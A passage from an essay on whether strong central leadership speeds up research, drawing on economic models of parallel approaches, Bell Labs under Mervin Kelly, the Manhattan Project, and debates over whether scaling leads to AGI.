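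The example depends heavily on the assumption of double speed. If the ten merged teams could work ten times as fast as one, they would test each approach in a tenth of a year. A director who chose the order at random would then find the answer in 0.55 years on average, sooner than the parallel teams. The break-even point for a random order is 5.5 times the speed of a single team. So the example favours parallel approaches only where extra people don't help much with any one of them, which is more likely when the work is puzzling over a strange result than when it is building a hundred components.

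Parallel work is faster than having one team try the approaches in turn, but it uses more labour. Ten teams working for a year use ten team-years. A single team would use only 5.5 team-years on average, because it could stop at the first success, but it would take 5.5 years. The merged teams use the most labour, at 27.5 team-years. Scherer showed that this trade-off between time and money is quite general. The sooner an organisation wants the answer, the more it should expect to pay, and each further cut in time costs more than the last.

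A compromise between making all the attempts at once and making them one at a time often works well. Scherer calculated the best plan for a profit-seeking organisation when each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and a success brings in $25,000 a year. If it had to make all its attempts in the first year, it should make 108, which would give it a 66 per cent chance of success. If it could spread them over two years and stop early, it should plan for up to 174. This raised the chance of success to 83 per cent and increased the profit substantially, while the average search lengthened only to 1.42 years. A third or fourth year added little more profit.

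General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disputed the trade-off. He insisted at a meeting in the early 1960s that the quickest way was also the cheapest. Scherer thought Schriever meant overheads, which an organisation keeps paying until a project ends. Both men can be right, because a badly run project can become faster and cheaper at the same time. Musk is good at finding such savings. Once the waste is gone, more speed has to come from trying more things at once.

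### A director can run ten approaches

Parallel search is an argument against a leader who narrows the search too early, not against having a strong leader. In the example, one person with a budget for ten teams could give each of them a different approach and have the answer in a year.

The economists who developed the theory of parallel approaches were advising people in charge. Nelson's model was for the Air Force, which paid for entire programmes. Abernathy and Rosenbloom (1969), in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*, treated the use of parallel approaches as the project manager's decision. The best-known case, the Manhattan Project's search for ways to make bomb material, was under a single command.

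Nelson's own example, as Scherer retells it, is a new fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. The tests have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once and then finish the best.

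| Prototypes | Expected total cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |

Two prototypes are cheaper and quicker than one, because the second makes it much less likely that the Air Force will end up with a poor design. If each month saved is worth $1 million, three are better still. Scherer objected that Nelson had overlooked the cheaper plan of building one prototype and starting another only if the first disappointed. Building up to three in turn lowers the expected cost to $80.4 million but raises the expected time to nearly 66 months. A leader who cares mostly about speed should still build several at once.

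A generalist with no opinion about wings could make this decision well. One person may even decide better than a committee, whose members may each want to protect a favourite design.

However, the example depends on having a list of designs, and basic researchers often have no such list, as at Bell Labs before the transistor. Sommer and Loch (2004), in *Selectionism and Learning in Projects with Complexity and Unforeseeable Uncertainty*, studied this kind of situation, in which a team doesn't know which factors will matter. They compared two strategies. An organisation can run several approaches independently and pick the best at the end, or pursue one line of work and keep changing it in response to surprises.

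One study simulated the search for a solution as a walk across a rugged landscape, where each spot is a possible solution, its height represents its quality, and searchers can explore only the ground near them. When the searchers knew which factors mattered, they needed more parallel trials as the problem became more complicated. When they did not, the best number of trials could go down as the problem became more complicated, because they learned less about the true result from each one. If the team could not test its ideas under realistic conditions, trial and error worked better than parallel trials.

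This is a model rather than a record of real projects, but the worry about tests applies to AI in practice. If ten new methods compete on small models and the ranking changes on large ones, the organisation may drop the best method and fund one that only looked good. More parallel trials of the same kind would not fix that; someone has to notice why the small tests are misleading.

In research by trial and error, the plan has to change whenever something unexpected happens, and the researchers at the bench usually see it first. Brattain and Bardeen could change direction as soon as they noticed the strange amplification. If they had needed approval from somebody who still believed in Shockley's design, they might have lost months. A director who works in the laboratory can react as quickly, but only in one or two laboratories at a time.

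### Approaches that fail together

The 65 per cent figure depends on the approaches being independent. Suppose instead that all ten rest on one assumption, which has an even chance of being true. If it is true, each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working, and if it is false, they all fail. Each approach still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one works drops from 65 to 45 per cent.

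A director who runs ten approaches may have far fewer than ten independent chances of success. Scherer observed that when one organisation works on several approaches at once, they all tend to follow "a fairly narrow conceptual line" that its senior professionals prefer. His example was the Air Force's early preference for heat sinks, which protect a missile's warhead by absorbing the heat of re-entry. A leader who sincerely wants variety may still reject proposals that sound silly and hire people who find the same things silly.

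Splitting the work between two organisations can help even if neither is better led, however forceful their leaders are, provided the leaders don't share the same mistake. Suppose five of the ten approaches in the example move to a second organisation, whose leader believes in a different assumption that also has an even chance of being true. The chance that at least one approach works rises from 45 to 56 per cent.

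Scherer gave no figures for how strong this tendency is. Separate organisations can also end up doing much the same thing, as Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) showed in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*. They started from the fact that scientists often make the same discovery independently. Some duplication is the natural result of sensible parallel work, they argued, but competing researchers choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society, because society needs only one success, whoever achieves it, while each researcher wants to be the one who succeeds.

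Two laboratories, for example, can each choose between a popular approach with a 40 per cent chance of working and an unusual one with a 20 per cent chance. If both choose the popular approach, they succeed or fail together and share the credit, so each can expect 20 per cent of a prize. If one switches to the unusual approach, the chance of a discovery rises from 40 to 52 per cent, but the laboratory that switched can expect only 16 per cent of a prize, counting a half share if both succeed. Each laboratory will therefore keep to the popular approach, although the world would be better off if one of them switched.

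A director in charge of both laboratories could order one of them to switch approaches, so the value of variety is, surprisingly, an argument for central direction. But the director would have to fund work that will probably fail, and keep funding it while the popular approach is going well.

Competition does sometimes lead laboratories to try different approaches without being told to. If the unusual approach had a 30 per cent chance, the laboratory that switched could expect 24 per cent of a prize instead of 20, so ambition alone would be enough reason to switch. If both laboratories ignored the prize and backed whatever was most likely to be true, they would both stay with the popular approach. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), the philosopher Philip Kitcher similarly argued that scientists who want fame may produce more successful science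 than those who only want the truth. The same slides credit Michael Strevens with the argument that giving all the credit to whoever discovers something first encourages a useful variety of methods.

Kitcher and Strevens therefore had more confidence in competition than Dasgupta and Maskin did. The example suggests that each side can be right, depending on the odds. Researchers will pursue an unpopular approach for the credit when it is nearly as promising as the popular one, but not when it looks much worse. Competing laboratories are most likely to neglect long shots, so a patient director with money could add the most by funding them.

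Competition can be fast even when firms duplicate each other's work. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, competing firms also spend more on research than is efficient, because losing the race costs them so much. The extra spending can bring the discovery sooner, though society may pay too much for it.

### How much researchers should hear from each other

Polanyi's helpers all work in full view of one another, and he assumed this was best. Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, found an exception. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), he imagines four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment, which they understand well, and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent. Each uses the treatment they think is better, so only two try the new one.

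Suppose the new treatment really is better, but both researchers who try it happen to get slightly disappointing results. In Zollman's example there is a 16 per cent chance of this. If all four researchers hear about both results, their estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better fall to 18, 30, 32 and 46 per cent, and nobody tries it again. Using the old treatment teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never find out they were wrong. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56 per cent, and her next trial might have corrected the mistake.

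If one of the four researchers were in charge, the outcome would depend heavily on which one. Nobody would have tried the new treatment under either of the two sceptics, while all four would have tried it under the most optimistic researcher, giving the group twice as much evidence after the first round.

Zollman then ran thousands of computer simulations of groups with different patterns of communication. In the sparsest pattern, the researchers sat in a ring and heard only from their two neighbours. In the densest, everyone heard from everyone. The groups in a ring found the better treatment more often but took much longer. Unlucky results spread slowly round the ring, so somebody usually kept testing the better treatment, but evidence in its favour spread slowly too.

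He also tried a ring with one member whose results everyone could see, which did worse than a plain ring but better than the fully connected group. After comparing all the possible networks of six people, he concluded that the harm came from the number of connections, not from having one person at the centre. So in this model, a famous scientist whom everybody listens to does no special harm. But the person at the centre only shares results, so the model doesn't test a leader who directs other people's research.

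Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested how far Zollman's result depended on the numbers he had chosen. In his simulations, the old action succeeded 50 per cent of the time and the better one 50.1 per cent, a difference that is very hard to detect. They varied the better action's success rate up to 70 per cent, the size of the group from 4 to 100, and the number of trials per round up to 6,000. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and hardly any difference between the options. In easier conditions, cutting connections slowed the group down without any benefit.

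If the goal is speed, this mostly supports Polanyi's view that researchers should work in sight of one another. An AI researcher can often score a method on thousands of test questions, and a large improvement should then be obvious to everyone who hears about it, so keeping teams apart would only delay them. The case for separation is stronger when tests are so expensive that a laboratory can run only a few, because one unlucky result could lead researchers to abandon a good idea.

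There are other ways to stop a group from settling too early. The conference abstract *Better than Best* describes models in which researchers hear everything but switch to an option better than their current one, rather than all switching to the best one so far. A fully connected group that does this can outperform a sparsely connected group whose members always choose the best.

Stubbornness can also preserve a variety of approaches. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that a simulated group of scientists stays diverse if its members begin with extreme beliefs, because it takes a lot of contrary evidence to make them give up. This is a better argument for forceful leaders than most, but it only works for a field with several of them, each stubborn about a different approach. However, when the simulated scientists had both extreme beliefs and little communication,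 they never came to agree. Stubborn and secretive laboratories might likewise keep working on their own approaches long after one of them had found the answer.

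## The case that it depends on the problem and on what the leader decides

Most of Musk's methods require a list of tasks, and Polanyi's objections apply mainly to problems for which nobody can write one. The two sides may have different problems in mind. On the third view, a strong leader can speed up work that people already know how to divide into tasks. When they don't know how, the leader can still help by choosing the problem, the people and the budget, but should leave the approach to the researchers.

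### Surface area

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) gives the clearest account of when extra effort helps. It examines how anyone could tell when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every kind of mental task, was close enough for a huge government project to build it. The paper's answer depends on a problem's "surface area", which is how far people can divide it into known sub-problems and work on them all at once.

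Suppose a project needs 40 years of work by one team. Some of the work has to happen in order, because each step depends on the one before, and teams can share out the rest. If *s* is the number of years of work that must happen in order, *d* is the number of team-years they can share, and *n* is the number of teams, the project takes

*s* + *d*/*n* years

The table compares a project with a large surface area to one with a small surface area.

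| Teams | 4 years in order, 36 shared | 36 years in order, 4 shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 40 years |
| 4 | 13 years | 37 years |
| 36 | 5 years | 36.1 years |

With 36 teams on the second project, hiring more people could save about a month at most. A new theory that turned it into the first kind of project would save 31 years. Levin and Maas therefore thought that theory had to advance first, and that money could help most afterwards.

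Their example is the atomic bomb. They wrote that the US government could have spent 4 or even 40 per cent of national output on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet broken the problem into parts such as enriching uranium or shaping the explosives, so nobody would have known what to spend the money on.

This thought experiment proves less than it seems to. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938. If lavish funding had led them to it in 1935, the money would have sped up basic research by three years, even though it produced no bomb by the deadline. The formula has the same weakness, because it uses a fixed time for work that must happen in order. When a step consists of finding the right idea, trying several approaches in parallel may shorten it, even though researchers can't divide the work.

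### The runway

Levin and Maas call a field "on the runway" when researchers have settled the main theory and a massive, well-funded effort could finish the job within a few years. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each took about 0.4 per cent of US output at their peak, or about $80 billion a year at 2020 output. The international fusion reactor ITER was expected to cost just under $2 billion a year.

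They described three possibilities for AGI:

1. AI research is approaching the runway but still needs basic discoveries. They thought this the most likely.
2. It is already there, and engineers could reach AGI by scaling up existing methods.
3. There is no runway, because a single cheap idea will suddenly make existing computers and programs capable of AGI.

They doubted the third because the Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the great physics experiments all needed large-scale engineering to finish. But a list of only giant projects will always make it look as if success takes a giant project. The transistor isn't on the list because a small group invented it on a modest budget.

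The value of a strong leader would depend on what AGI still requires. If the remaining work is a list of known tasks, Musk's methods should work. If AGI depends on one unexpected idea, a leader could do little except hire people who might have it and give them time.

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a field is ready:

1. Researchers can list sub-problems that would together solve the whole problem.
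2. They know roughly how much improvement they would get from more data, compute or training time.
3. Progress depends more on things money can buy, such as computers, than on discoveries by a few gifted people.
4. There are several approaches to each likely obstacle, so one failure does not stop the project.
5. Tests give quick results.
6. Well-informed companies and governments act as if the field is ready.

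These signs vary in usefulness. Having several approaches makes a large budget easier to spend, but it can mean that nobody knows which one will work. Nelson and Klein recommended parallel approaches for uncertain projects for that reason. Fast tests help in any field. The first two signs are more informative because they are hard to satisfy without understanding the problem. The sixth is only evidence of what other people believe.

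### What has changed since 2020

Levin and Maas relied heavily on the sixth sign when they judged that AI had not reached the runway. Almost no leading laboratory described AGI as a problem with a settled theory, and there were no credible rumours of a secret government project. No AI laboratory received even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion. Levin and Maas reasoned that somebody in Silicon Valley would have funded any group that could make a convincing case that AGI was near.

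Levin and Maas had expected that only a few of the richest governments could afford a project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo, but investment in AI has since reached that scale. In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In the interview, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel cited public estimates that companies like OpenAI were spending $5 to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. He also put investment in AI at about 1 per cent of national output, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share at its peak. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026), those four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more on buildings and equipment than the year before.

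So this argument for "not yet" no longer works. By Levin and Maas's reasoning, a laboratory that suddenly attracts far more money has probably found useful ways to spend it, which suggests the surface area has grown.

The spending is still weak evidence that anyone has a correct roadmap to AGI. Much of it pays for computers that run existing products, which can make money whether or not AGI arrives. Investors may also fund a plan they expect to fail. A $50 billion plan that would bring in $1 trillion if it worked would be worth trying at any chance of success above 5 per cent.

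Managers can sincerely believe they are on the runway and be wrong. Levin and Maas think this happened with the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme that ran from 1983 to 1993. They add that premature attempts don't rule out a later success.

Sutskever suggested that companies also spend so much on scaling because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". Managers who buy more data and compute know they will get a better model, but they have no such assurance when they pay researchers to look for new ideas. If he is right, companies would put most of their money into scaling even if a lack of new ideas were the real obstacle.

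### Whether scaling is the roadmap

One of the two main reasons people think scaling can lead to AGI is historical. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. This history is encouraging for scaling, but someone had to invent those general methods before they could be scaled.

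The other reason is a regular pattern in the results of training on text. As researchers increased compute, along with the size of the model and the amount of data, the model's error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve. In its simplest form the curve is

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *L* is the error, *C* is the compute, and *a* and *b* are numbers that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *b* is 0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent, and a hundred times as much cuts it by about 21 per cent. This is very close to the second sign on Levin and Maas's list. A manager can estimate the benefit of a larger training run before paying for it, which nobody could do for Shockley's amplifier.

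However, the curve predicts only the error. Nobody can use it to work out how low the error must go before a model can run a laboratory or learn an unfamiliar job, or whether better prediction will ever be enough. A company can therefore forecast its next model's error accurately without knowing how many models away AGI is.

Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said AI was now returning to research, "just with big computers". One of his reasons is that the supply of text is finite. Companies have therefore moved compute into reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at tasks. But a model can take thousands of steps before it gets a score, so it learns little from each attempt. Patel said he knew of no scaling relationship for the new methods as clean as the one for text, and Sutskever didn't offer one.

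His deeper reason is that models are much worse than people at generalising, which means applying what they have learned to new situations. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other does very well after 100 hours. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks current models are like a more extreme version of the first.

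LeCun reaches a similar conclusion. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling large language models, which are trained mainly on text, "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text leaves out much of what children learn by watching and handling things, and that AI needs to learn how the physical world behaves. Sutskever credits him with observing that people learn to drive in about ten hours.

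Sutskever thinks that mathematics and programming are better tests than driving, because evolution may have given people most of the vision and coordination that driving requires. Our ancestors had no use for mathematics or programming, yet people learn them from little practice. He takes this as a sign that human brains use some better method of learning that nobody has yet built into a machine.

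Supporters of scaling can accept all this and still draw a different conclusion. A company has to train a model only once and can then copy it as often as it likes, so slow learning is much less of a drawback for a model than for a person. Patel also pointed out that models already do better than the average person at mathematics and programming, however much practice they needed.

Both sides also have money at stake. Sutskever's company has raised $3 billion, less than Patel estimates OpenAI spends on experiments in a year, so Sutskever has an interest in saying that ideas matter more than compute. Companies that have bought large data centres have an interest in saying that compute matters more.

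Models have improved quickly since the interview, but that doesn't settle the argument. Sutskever later clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Companies have also changed their training methods, so scale doesn't explain all of the improvement. Better evidence against his view would be a model that learned new skills from as few examples as a person needs, after its makers had changed only its size.

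The dispute matters to leaders because scaling can hide a mistake. An engineer whose rocket explodes knows at once that something is wrong, but a leader who scales up a method that can never reach AGI still gets a better model every time and may take years to notice. On the evidence so far, scaling gives companies a good plan for improving their current models, but nobody has shown that it will lead to AGI. An AI company can therefore have one project that needs tight direction and another that needs freedom.

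### What Kelly decided at Bell Labs

Mervin Kelly, who helped set up the transistor group at Bell Labs and later became president of the laboratories, is the best-known example of a leader who gave researchers this kind of freedom. Missouri S&T's *Inventing the future at ‘the idea factory’* (2025), drawing on Jon Gertner's history of the laboratories, describes him as hiring the best researchers he could find and then not interfering with their work.

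John Pierce, who worked under Mervin Kelly, avoided seeking him out "for fear of being struck by lightning". Pierce (1975), in *Mervin Joe Kelly*, recalls that Kelly turned dark red when provoked, made his own decisions, and expected obedience on everything from working hours to the direction of technical programmes. Kelly twice submitted his resignation because he thought AT&T was underfunding important work, and both times he got the money. When he became director of research in 1936, his superiors reportedly placed people directly beneath him who could withstand his personality and protect the staff below.

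Kelly could be forceful without taking away his researchers' freedom because he was forceful about some decisions and left others to them. This is easier to see with the four decisions described earlier.

Management had the final say on which field to study, although the idea came partly from its staff. Shockley argued in 1945 that Bell should do more work on solid-state physics, and Kelly and others agreed. The early reports gave the project's aim as a better understanding of semiconductors and mentioned possible devices only as examples of what might result. Kelly did encourage people to look for devices the telephone business could use, and Shockley later said this helped lead him to his invention.

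Management also controlled staffing and funding. It put physicists, chemists and metallurgists together because it expected them to help one another. According to Nelson, managers steered research at Bell mainly through hiring, and he found no geneticists there and few organic chemists. Managers avoided telling established scientists to stay out of a subject, but if someone wandered for too long without interesting results, they asked that person to come back or leave.

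The researchers themselves chose how many approaches to try and which to back. They came up with three designs for an amplifier. The first, by Shockley, failed, and Bardeen and Brattain discovered the second by accident. The third, the junction transistor, came from trying to explain the second.

Electric current in a semiconductor is carried by negative electrons and positive "holes", which are places where an electron is missing. Each crystal has many more of one than the other, and researchers had been ignoring the scarcer kind. The unexpected amplification made sense if the scarcer kind mattered, and once Shockley saw this, he could design a better, three-layer transistor on paper.

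If Kelly had ordered everyone in 1946 to work on the most promising design, he would presumably have chosen Shockley's first one. He could not have chosen the junction transistor, because nobody had thought of it. Nelson believed that a director is badly placed to choose even among known options, because good scientists often have hunches that prove right but that they cannot yet explain to others.

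Bell changed its methods as soon as the transistor worked. Early in 1948 it set up a separate development group under Jack Morton, and by 1950 more people were working on development than on research. Much work remained, since slamming a door could change how an early transistor performed. Laboratory policy discouraged researchers from going beyond a simple working model, so that product work would not crowd out research.

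The change followed a general rule of Kelly's. He called research and the first exploration of new devices "non-scheduled" work, and wanted researchers to have as much freedom as they would have in a university. Once the laboratories had chosen a specific product, engineers followed a careful programme. He placed a systems engineering group between research and engineering, with about a tenth of the scientific and technical staff, to decide what was ready to develop.

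Bell was unusually well placed to do this. It earned a steady income from telephone service, which Pierce thought far more favourable to research than a manufacturer's fluctuating sales. He also warned that Kelly's system needed inspired leadership, because under weaker managers research could drift from what the company needed. Kelly said that only an expert in research could wisely set its programmes, salaries and freedoms. A leader who leaves the approach open still needs to know enough to recognise good researchers.

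Kelly sometimes left people alone when he should have stepped in. According to PBS (1999), he had warnings that Bardeen was unhappy working with Shockley but did nothing, and Bardeen left for the University of Illinois. Kelly would not have had to choose between their theories to settle the quarrel.

Morton made the opposite mistake. He led the work of turning the transistor from a curiosity into a reliable product, but as a vice-president he failed to see the potential of microchips, which put many components on one piece of semiconductor. Riordan (2006), in *How Bell Labs Missed the Microchip*, blames his intimidating manner, which let his wrong decisions go unchallenged. His forcefulness may have helped Bell while the goal was clear but harmed it when the company had to choose between technologies. Riordan's account is one historian's judgement of one man, though, and a timid manager could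 have missed microchips too.

### What this view predicts

People can cite Bell Labs in support of strong leaders, by pointing to Kelly's temper and his resignations, or of free research, by pointing to Bardeen and Brattain's accidental discovery. The view that the answer depends on the problem and on the leader's decisions is even easier to defend, because it seems able to explain any result. Its supporters can say that the problem was ready if a forceful leader succeeds, and that it was too early if he fails.

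The way out is to judge the problem before anyone knows the result. At the start of a project, people with no stake in it could record whether researchers can list the sub-problems, whether they know what more money or compute would buy, and how reliable their tests are. They should ignore how much others are spending, since that would only measure confidence. The view then makes predictions that could turn out to be false:

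- Extra money and central direction should bring the result forward much more in fields that score well than in fields that score badly.
- In fields that score badly, groups whose leaders leave the approach open should make more discoveries than groups with similar staff and budgets whose leaders pick one approach early. In fields that score well, that advantage should disappear or reverse.
- A leader who takes one project from research into development should find the second stage much easier to schedule.

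It would weaken this view if directors who picked one approach early in an uncertain field repeatedly beat rivals with similar resources. A single win would prove little, because somebody will occasionally guess right. If the view is right, an AI company leader who is good at building things should catch up quickly in compute and in the quality of familiar kinds of model, but should have no similar advantage in finding new methods.

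Kelly made a stricter prediction, that mixing research with development wastes time. Before Bell began full development of the Nike anti-aircraft missile, its planners checked whether the necessary knowledge existed and found one gap, in radar. Researchers filled that gap first, and Kelly said the finished missile closely matched the original plan. He knew of large military projects that had mixed research and development, probably to save time, and said they had lost time instead. He did not name those projects, and he was judging his own organisation. The Manhattan Project challenges his rule, because its leaders started building factories while important scientific questions were still open.

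## Whether the Manhattan Project sped up research or engineering

People who want a crash programme for AI often point to the Manhattan Project, which built two working kinds of atomic bomb in three years. Its leaders directed research and engineering at the same time, so it is possible to compare how much difference they made to each. Some people take the project as proof that a forceful, well-funded effort can speed up science. Others think that physicists had already made the important discoveries, so the leaders only had to organise the engineering.

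### What physicists knew in 1942

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, they start a chain reaction that can grow into an explosion. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, five years before Otto Hahn discovered fission in uranium. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each had the same idea within about a week of the news of fission.

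Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that works in a bomb. In spring 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, explained how nearly pure uranium-235 could explode. They apparently did this in a few days, without any official request (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026, *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*).

The ideas that made the bomb possible came from a few people whom nobody was directing, much as Polanyi would have expected. But many questions were still open when Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the project in September 1942. Nobody had produced a chain reaction until Fermi's team did so in Chicago that December.

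Nobody knew the critical mass, the amount of material a bomb would need. In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their estimate was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds of plutonium, the true figure could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for between ten and a thousand guests. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes this as evidence that nobody could have made a reliable plan.

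Plutonium was a new element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. It also works in a bomb, and chemists can separate it from uranium far more easily than they can separate two forms of uranium from each other. But a group at Berkeley had first isolated it only in early 1941, in amounts too small to see. Nobody knew how it behaved as a metal, or how to extract it from tonnes of radioactive fuel. Oppenheimer and his colleagues had discussed implosion, the method eventually used to detonate it, as one of several possibilities at a seminar in July 1942, but nobody had tried it.

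Physicists had good reason to think a bomb was possible, but they did not know which approach would produce one before the war ended.

### Building before the research was finished

The two main forms of uranium are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 per cent. By 1941, according to Lenfle, scientists had identified seven methods of separating them, and the project eventually used three. In May 1942 James Conant, one of the scientists overseeing the work, wrote to his superior Vannevar Bush that five ways of making bomb material looked equally promising. He warned that anyone who dropped two or three of them "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

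They did narrow the list that November. On the advice of Groves and Conant, the project's Military Policy Committee approved full-scale plants for two methods of separating uranium:

- In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through membranes with millions of tiny holes. The lighter molecules get through slightly more often, so the gas becomes a little richer in uranium-235 each time.
- In electromagnetic separation, a magnet bends the paths of charged uranium atoms inside a vacuum tank. The lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a different place.

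The committee kept a third method, the centrifuge, going as a small research effort. Work on plutonium continued alongside all of this.

Engineers would normally have built a small pilot plant first to find the faults cheaply, but the leaders decided not to wait for one. Groves later wrote that they had to design the plants from "the most meager laboratory data". At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, builders put up a gaseous diffusion plant, one of the largest buildings in the world, before anyone could make a suitable membrane for it. Problems with the membranes then delayed feeding gas into the plant until January 1945.

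Suppose that research on a membrane takes two years and building the factory that will use it takes another two. Doing both at once instead of one after the other cuts the total from four years to two, provided the research succeeds and the membrane fits the factory, but the researchers don't work any faster. Groves saved time by starting the engineering early and accepting that he might have to scrap an enormous factory, and he could make that decision without knowing anything about membranes.

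DuPont did the same with the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state. When construction began, chemists in Chicago were still studying twelve processes for extracting the plutonium. Lenfle does not say who made the final choice, but he quotes the project's official report on the research in general. Scientists could have studied many of the topics for years, so the project's leaders picked the problems most likely to give useful results soon. A director can save time this way by leaving most questions unanswered, which is sensible when the goal is to build a bomb but much less so when it is to understand a new element.

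Kelly said that mixing research with development loses time, and the Manhattan Project is a strong counterexample. Lenfle thinks that with less pressure, its leaders would probably have done the basic research first and finished years later. But they could afford mistakes that would have ruined Bell Labs, so Kelly's rule may still hold for organisations that cannot pay for several factories in the hope that one works.

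### How a rejected method saved the uranium programme

By spring 1944 neither uranium plant was enriching enough material, and the leaders had treated the two methods as competitors. In June, Oppenheimer, who now directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, suggested using a third method, thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson had been developing for the Navy. It relies on lighter and heavier molecules tending to separate between a hot surface and a cold one. The project had passed it over, partly because scientists doubted that it would work and partly, according to Wikipedia's *S-50 (Manhattan Project)*, because of rivalry between the Army and the Navy.

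Oppenheimer saw that thermal diffusion could slightly enrich uranium before it went to the other plants, even though the process could not produce material for a bomb by itself. Groves appointed a committee to look at Abelson's work on the process, then gave a contractor 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant.

The new plant raised the share of uranium-235 from about 0.7 to 0.86 per cent, so each tonne going into the next plant contained about a fifth more uranium-235. The early steps are also unusually laborious. Popp and colleagues note that getting from 0.7 to 3 per cent takes a third of all the separation work. In February 1945 the committee in charge of production worked out that the best order was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, and results in April confirmed this.

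The Manhattan Project's leaders added a uranium enrichment method late in the project and ran three competing methods in sequence. Lenfle argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches missed this option because they assumed that a manager starts with a fixed list and picks the best. He says it worked because all three plants produced uranium with a higher share of uranium-235, so one plant could feed another without any redesign. Competing AI methods can't always be combined this easily.

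The idea also required somebody who could see the whole programme, because Abelson's group was working for the Navy and each Oak Ridge team was trying to make its own method succeed. Oppenheimer could connect them because he badly needed the uranium and had no plant of his own to defend, and Groves could act on the idea at once. Leadership clearly saved time here, mostly by combining methods that other people had already developed.

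### Implosion

The simplest design for a bomb was a gun that fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, so that together they exceed the critical mass. Groves and Oppenheimer made it the first priority at Los Alamos. But they decided from the start not to rely on it, and had a small group study implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium crush it. An even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

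In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Some plutonium atoms split on their own and release neutrons, and in this sample they did so five times as often as in the earlier samples made in a cyclotron. The reactor was turning some of the plutonium into a heavier, less stable form. In a gun-type bomb, the stray neutrons would start the chain reaction while the two pieces of plutonium were still approaching each other, and the bomb would blow itself apart before most of the plutonium had split. By July the scientists were sure the plutonium gun would never work.

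Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory in two weeks and moved most of its people and equipment to implosion. He dropped the gun design, but told Groves in a letter on 18 July that the measurements were new and might be misleading, so for the next month the laboratory should be able to return to the old programme without losing more than a month's work.

Implosion required real research. The scientists had to make the plutonium collapse with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had ever done, and the problem required fluid physics that many of them did not know well. They settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it successfully on 16 July, a year after the reorganisation.

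The work on implosion is the best evidence in the project that a director can speed up research. Oppenheimer narrowed the choice of bomb, but within implosion he had teams attack each question with several overlapping methods. He could use hundreds of extra people because they could divide the problem, with one group working on the shaped explosives, another on the device that released the first neutrons, and another on the electronics that fired all the detonators together. In Levin and Maas's terms, implosion had a large surface area even though nobody knew the answers.

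He also had earlier work to build on. The small group had been working on implosion since 1943, and the mathematician John von Neumann had made important suggestions that autumn. If Groves and Oppenheimer had put everyone on the gun at the start, there would have been no implosion programme to expand. Ord thinks that even with this earlier work, the bomb would probably not have been ready in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky.

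Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium at Los Alamos where scientists learned what other groups were doing. Groves accepted it, although he thought it was more useful for morale than for information. The colloquium let scientists follow each other's work, like the helpers in Polanyi's jigsaw analogy, but at Los Alamos someone also had the authority to move half of them to a different problem.

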